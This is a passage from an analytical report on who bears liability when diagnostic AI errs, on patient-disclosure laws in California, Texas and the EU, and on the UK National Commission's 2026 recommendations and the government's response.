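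Clinicians' views on who should be responsible are less clear. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, managers and developers at one NHS trust. Of these, 70% thought clinicians should bear the main responsibility for what happens to patients, and 57.5% thought developers or the institution should share it. The percentages overlap because some people held both views. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

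A good argument for making one person clearly responsible is that patients then know whom to ask for an explanation and whom to sue. It also gives the person who signs the diagnosis a reason to check it properly. If responsibility is divided among a doctor, a hospital and a software company, each can blame the others, and an ill patient has to work out who made the mistake.

A patient can sue one party without leaving the clinician to bear the whole cost. In England, a patient can recover full compensation from any one of the defendants liable for the same damage, and that defendant can claim a share from the others. An NHS trust could therefore pay the woman first and then pursue the software company, which it is better able to do than she is. This would help divide the liability, but the radiologist would still face the complaint, the investigation and the damage to her reputation.

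But making the clinician solely responsible does not guarantee that the patient is compensated. If the software marked nothing and the nodule was so faint that a competent radiologist could have missed it, the radiologist was not negligent. If the software also performed as well as people were entitled to expect, the product was not defective, and the woman has no claim against anyone for the missed cancer. Berz suggests that where the opacity of AI makes it impractical to work out who was at fault, legislators could consider no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. This report covers proposals to share responsibility before anything goes wrong in its discussion of the UK Commission.

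### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union has made it easier to sue the maker. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based software, a point that remains in doubt in England. A maker can also be liable for defects it later introduces through an update.

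Suppose the woman lives in an EU country and her hospital starts using new nodule software in 2027. She would still have to prove that the software was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive would help her in several ways.

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
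2. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the software was defective. The same applies if she shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the software was defective and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

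The maker can try to disprove each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. But it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. This limit matters for assistive AI because American courts have often treated the doctor's final decision as a reason not to hold the developer liable.

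A wrong result does not always mean that the software is defective under the directive. Software that misses one cancer in ten may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect, particularly if the maker stated its error rate and radiologists miss more. The directive also does not cover negligence by doctors and hospitals, which remains a matter for each country's law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove negligence involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Berz notes that the proposal treated cases where a clinician acts on AI advice as raising no special difficulty, so it might have done little for this patient.

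The hospital may hold the record of what the software showed the radiologist, but the directive's disclosure rule applies to the maker the woman is suing. The record may also no longer exist. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, hospitals will have to keep these systems' logs for at least six months. Her cancer was discovered after 14 months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then, unless rules on medical records required it to keep them longer.

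English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence, but Berz explains that this depends partly on whether the party had a duty to keep it. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing telephone log did not help the patient because nobody was obliged to keep it. A hospital that wants to be fair to both its patients and its radiologists should therefore store the software's output and version with the scan and, if the radiologist overruled the software, the reason.

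## What patients are told, and the UK Commission of 2025–2026

A saved record of what the software found helps a patient only if she knows that software was used on her scan. Laws in California, Texas and the European Union now require someone to tell patients about AI in certain situations, but each leaves out many ordinary diagnoses.

### Who has to tell the patient

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

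AB 3030 doesn't require an AI notice on a message that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed. Guardrailed AMIE could write to patients in California without mentioning AI, since a doctor approves each message. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have somebody check what the AI writes, and a doctor who adopts a message as her own can fairly send it under her name. But the law sets no standard for how carefully she must read it, and in Google's test the reviewers' edits made more of AMIE's diagnoses worse than better. The woman with the cough would get no notice about her scan either, because AB 3030 doesn't apply to software that marks nodules for a radiologist and doesn't write to patients.

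In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. They must also review the records the AI creates, but unlike in California, this review does not exempt them from telling patients. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, has applied since January 2026 and covers AI used in a health service or treatment. The provider must give notice by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The law is awkwardly drafted, because the notice is supposed to say that the patient is interacting with an AI system, but patients do not interact with software that reads their CT scans. The law also allows the notice to be a link, which a patient filling in forms at reception could easily miss.

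In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When such a decision uses health data, the hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that permits it. It must tell her that the decision is automated and give her meaningful information about the logic. She can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. These rules probably cover an all-clear from ChestLink, but they usually don't cover a radiologist's report made with nodule software.

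That boundary may move. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same reasoning applies when a radiologist nearly always agrees with the software, although the case was not about medicine.

The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, and entitles those people to an explanation. Both requirements apply only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Neither applies to most diagnostic AI, which is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device and not because it is listed in Annex III. The Act does require makers of chatbots to let users know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

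| Law | Who must tell the patient | When | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | The hospital, clinic or practice | In the message, unless a professional has reviewed it | Action by the state's health regulators or medical boards |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner | Not specified | Penalties of $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one |
| Texas HB 149 | The provider of the service | By the first day of the service, or later in an emergency | Penalties, after 60 days to put the matter right |
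| EU GDPR | The hospital, for decisions made by software alone | When it collects her data | Fines, and compensation if the breach harmed her |
| EU AI Act | The maker, for chatbots | At the first interaction | Fines |

Of these laws, only the GDPR expressly lets a patient claim compensation. She would have to show that the breach caused her harm, which is difficult if she would have agreed to the use of the software anyway. In Texas, the attorney general can penalise a doctor for not disclosing the use of AI, but the patient receives nothing.

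### What disclosure does to trust

Doctors have some reason to worry about how patients will react to the use of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, described as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People who thought AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

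The same researchers then tested attitudes to the doctors themselves. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, but only by fractions of a point on a five-point scale. They also had somewhat less trust in doctors who used AI only for administration. That suggests they were reacting partly to the word "AI", since administrative software has no bearing on a doctor's ability to diagnose illness.

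A study closer to ordinary care found a smaller effect. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke about replies to patients' messages. The panel members slightly preferred the replies AI had written. Telling them that AI was the author lowered their satisfaction a little, but most were satisfied either way.

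All three studies used invented situations, and most participants were judging doctors they would never meet. A patient who has trusted her GP for ten years may react differently. The studies also did not test how patients react when they discover afterwards that nobody told them, which a hospital ought to consider before deciding to say nothing.

Telling patients that AI is involved might also make a diagnosis worse. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients could be less willing to mention sensitive matters, such as a history of drug use, if they knew AI was processing the consultation. If the woman with the cough kept quiet about smoking, both her doctor and any software would underestimate her risk of cancer. This is a good reason to tell patients who will see what they say, as well as that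 AI is involved. It does not justify keeping the AI secret, because patients would then reveal things while mistaken about who or what was listening.

### Whether patients should have to consent

A hospital that tells patients it uses AI still makes the decision to use it. In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, Ploug, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that patients need rights they can exercise themselves, as well as controls on product risks. These include rights to consent to AI, to refuse it and to get a second opinion.

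Ploug and the philosopher Søren Holm had set out the case for refusal earlier, in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They argue that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, which AI might not do. Patients may also reasonably distrust systems that are opaque and possibly biased. Their most unusual argument is that a patient can have rational concerns about AI's effects on health care and society, and should not have to take part. A patient could still object on these grounds even if the software were better than every doctor in the hospital.

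A right to refuse is easy to honour if a radiologist reads every image anyway, because she can read one without the software's marks. It is harder to honour when the software replaces a person. About one patient in seven declined an autonomous decision from DERM, and each of them needs to see a dermatologist, whatever the software would have concluded. A hospital that honours refusals must also keep staff who can do the work unaided. A right to a second opinion places a similar demand on staff. NHS patients currently have no legal right to one, although doctors rarely refuse a request.

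Other writers doubt that patients need to be told. Joshua Hatherley, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, rejects the main arguments for a general duty, including those based on risk and patient autonomy. He also warns that disclosure could help hospitals and companies avoid accountability for harm by replying that the patient knew. Doctronic's original terms of service suggest that this worry is realistic. The answer is to stop companies from treating a notice as a waiver, which a disclosure law could do in one sentence.

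Existing consent law gives only a partial answer. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about a treatment's material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it. Having a dermatologist look at a lesion is plainly an alternative to discharge by software alone. A radiologist reading a scan with a few AI marks on the screen is much harder to describe as a separate treatment that needs its own consent. I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that US law generally does not require doctors to disclose that they used AI.

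*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) proposes a more practical test, based on how likely a tool is to cause physical harm and whether patients could act on the information. A patient cannot sensibly weigh up a sepsis algorithm while a nurse is phoning the doctor about its alert. She does not need to consent, but her record should mention the alert so that she can find out about it later. For nodule software, a short notice before the scan is enough, because a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. When software will send a patient home without anyone looking at her case, the hospital should ask her first and offer a review by a professional instead.

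### Who sat on the UK Commission

The UK is still deciding what patients should be told. In September 2025 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor who runs a research centre on AI regulation, chaired the commission. His deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. According to the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the commission's members included clinicians, researchers, patient advocates and experts from Google and Microsoft.

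Four working groups represented health systems, technology companies, government departments and the authorities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. None was specifically for patients, though Hughes led the one on health systems. The Commission could recommend what it liked, but the regulator it was advising, the MHRA, took part throughout. The MHRA supplied the Commission's staff, and its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, chaired the group of government departments.

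Patients took part mainly by responding to surveys and other consultations. The Commission says it heard from more than 12,000 people, most of them in this way. Its research partner, the Health Foundation, also held workshops with 78 members of the public. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the principles that came out of the workshops, which include treating accuracy as the top priority and human oversight as a critical condition. These two principles can conflict because a doctor's review can make the results of very accurate software worse, so patients who want both may one day have to choose between them.

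### How the 761 responses differed

In December 2025 the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence, to which 761 individuals and organisations replied. Of those who said whether they were an individual or an organisation, 68% were individuals. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe people with an interest in the subject, not the British public. MHRA (2026) reports these differences between the four main groups.

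| | Patients and public | Healthcare professionals | Healthcare providers | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | 34% want significant reform, 35% a complete overhaul | Most want significant reform | Most want significant reform | Most want significant reform |
| Rules on transparency | 83% say insufficient | 66% say insufficient | 64% say insufficient | 54% say insufficient |
| Rules on data | 82% say insufficient | Between patients and industry | Between patients and industry | 37% say insufficient, 48% sufficient |
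| Current rules overall | 77% say too loose | 52% say too loose, 37% too restrictive | 38% say too loose, 48% too restrictive | 65% say too restrictive |
| Liability law | 75% say unfit for AI | 50% say unfit, 36% that it has gaps | 49% say unfit, 33% that it has gaps | 62% say it has gaps, 14% that it is sufficient |

(The figures for "too loose" and "too restrictive" include people who answered "somewhat".)

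All four groups wanted change, but for different reasons. Patients thought the rules protected them too little, while companies thought the rules slowed them down. Professionals leaned towards the patients' view, and provider organisations leaned towards that of the companies. The English radiology study found a similar split between front-line staff and managers.

Patients objected to companies profiting from NHS records without clear consent or a fair return to the public. Companies wanted standard templates and clearer guidance to make access easier. The disputes over the Royal Free and Foresight involved the same disagreement, and better guidance would not have resolved either, because patients and GPs objected to what the records were used for.

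People disagreed about liability less than the table suggests. Companies thought existing law works in most cases, and it does work in simple ones, such as when a doctor ignores a clear report. Patients are more likely to be thinking of cases where they cannot find out who was at fault. The call for evidence asked who should be liable if a professional wrongly overrides a correct AI, or wrongly follows a mistaken one. Some respondents chose the professional, some the provider and some the manufacturer, but there was strong agreement that responsibility should be shared. It is easier to agree on that principle than on how large each share should be. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, told the MHRA that "fragmented liability fosters a pervasive fear environment" and asked for clearer guidance.

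There was more real agreement about oversight. Patients expected a clinician to check decisions that involve AI, professionals worried about relying on it too much, and companies supported keeping a person involved. Companies also have a legal reason to support this, since a doctor's final decision can shield the developer from liability. Yet part of the NHS was already using DERM to discharge patients without a doctor.

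### What the Commission recommended

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. In its foreword, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the public's wish for AI to do what it is good at and people to do what they are good at. In the earlier cases, the parties often disagreed about what AI is good at, so this wish does not settle how to divide the work.

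Staged authorisation is the most novel proposal. The MHRA compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new product would first go to hospitals that have shown they can manage it, under close supervision and with extra safeguards, and would get fuller authorisation if it performed well. Utah's pilots also move in stages, but they rely on the state agreeing not to enforce licensing rules against particular companies, whereas the British stages would be a regular part of device approval. As in Utah, much will depend on whether the regulator sets the required standard of performance before a product starts.

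A patient whose scan goes to software with provisional authorisation has a stronger claim to be told about it than one whose hospital uses an established product, because she is helping to produce the evidence on whether the software works.

The Commission wants continuous monitoring of products after authorisation. Manufacturers would report regularly on their products' performance and have clear procedures for reporting a decline. If a product's software will change, its manufacturer could agree the permitted changes in advance, as the FDA already allows. The MHRA would gain stronger powers, including fines. The Commission also worries about software that manufacturers place in Class I, the lowest-risk category, and register themselves without outside assessment. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission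 thinks some of these products may need more scrutiny before use.

To monitor AI, hospitals would need staff to collect performance data and respond to it, and Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* expects this to increase the burden on them. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, said the test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems needed. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, supported monitoring because his company has seen performance change once AI is in routine use. Newton's Tree monitors AI for the NHS, so it stands to gain. Even so, the fall in recorded cancers after DERM's update is the kind of change that somebody should investigate quickly.

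The recommendations on responsibility start with contracts. A hospital and a manufacturer would write down which of them must control each risk and meet each legal requirement, so that front-line staff are not left with all the responsibility. Hospitals would get a toolkit to judge whether they are ready to use AI, and would have to train their staff. These measures address the "liability sink" problem before a hospital has paid, when it has most influence. A contract can also give away things that patients would have refused, as happened with the Royal Free's contract with DeepMind.

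The recommendations on trust concern patients most directly. The Commission recommends that the public be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including reports of harm, as they already can for medicines. It also wants patients to know when AI is used in their care, through what the MHRA calls a "proportionate approach". Its summary describes this as a new expectation to be informed. Eastern Eye wrote that patients could gain a right to know, but an expectation is weaker than a right, especially if there are no consequences when a hospital ignores it.

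The Commission asks the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together to ensure that patients have "access to redress" when care falls below what they could reasonably expect. It does not propose a particular scheme or a body to run one.

Professional organisations and companies welcomed the report. The Royal College of Radiologists was pleased with its support for monitoring, and the Royal College of Pharmacy stressed that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. In *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, techUK approved of lighter rules for low-risk tools and said the report included many of its members' priorities. One reason for the broad support may be that the report leaves much to be negotiated later, including proposals that would set the parties against each other, such as a fixed share of liability for manufacturers.

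### What the government has answered

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after they appeared. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) gives initial next steps for each. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), lists ten priorities for the coming year, including stronger monitoring, accountability and transparency. It adds that the response makes no immediate change to the law.

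The government has promised a preliminary implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027, with targets and deadlines for each change, according to a Brazilian news report, *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026). The MHRA has invited companies to join the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which they test products with the regulator's help. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after they enter use.

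The larger changes need legislation. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government has committed to legislative reform. A Health Bill would let ministers create a licensing system for medical devices, including software. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that under this system the MHRA might assess products itself instead of relying on outside bodies, but later regulations would set out the details.

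### What a patient could use after a wrong diagnosis

Suppose all 44 recommendations are in force in England, and the woman learns that her scan from 14 months earlier showed a cancer. The software had marked nothing, and the radiologist had agreed with that result.

| Recommendation | What she could do with it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Informing patients | Ask what the software found | Whether the notice reached her and named the product |
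| Public safety information | See whether others have reported the same failure | Knowing the product, and preferably the version |
| Better incident reporting | Report the missed cancer to the MHRA | Somebody investigating the report |
| Access to redress | Perhaps seek compensation by an easier route | A scheme that does not yet exist |
| Responsibilities in contracts | Nothing directly | The hospital using the contract to recover money from the maker |
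| Staged authorisation, monitoring and fines | Nothing for herself | These may protect later patients |
| Readiness toolkit and staff training | Nothing | These describe good practice |

The first two rows are much more useful together. A public database of faults is no use to a patient who has been told only that "AI may be used in your care". If her letter named the software, she could search for it, and a record of similar misses might help her show that the maker knew about a weakness. Naming the product would cost a hospital almost nothing.

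She can already report a faulty device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but some health professionals who answered the call for evidence did not know that it covers devices. Reporting brings her no compensation, though it might prevent the next missed cancer. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in NHS care, wants patients to have easy ways to raise such concerns (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

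English law lets a patient enforce a term meant for her benefit in the contract between the hospital and the maker, but commercial contracts usually exclude this right. The contract could still help her indirectly by requiring the maker to keep records and explain failures to the hospital, which could then pass that information on to her. On the day of the Commission's report, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on how its schemes cover AI. This should make it clearer to hospitals which claims they are insured for, though the patient would still have to prove hers.

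Existing law may give her more than any of the recommendations. Under the duty of candour, an NHS hospital that discovers it has seriously harmed a patient must tell her, apologise and give a true account of what it knows. If it knows that software missed the nodule, it should include that in the account. She can also ask for a copy of her records. Both rights depend on the hospital having noticed the mistake and kept the software's output, but neither currently requires it to keep that output for as long as a cancer might take to appear.

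The recommendation on redress could make the most difference to her, but the main obstacle is its wording, which covers only care that falls below a reasonable standard. That is close to what a negligence claim already requires, so she would still get nothing if neither the radiologist nor the maker was at fault. To help her, the organisations that the department brings together would have to go further than the Commission asked and pay for some injuries that were nobody's fault.
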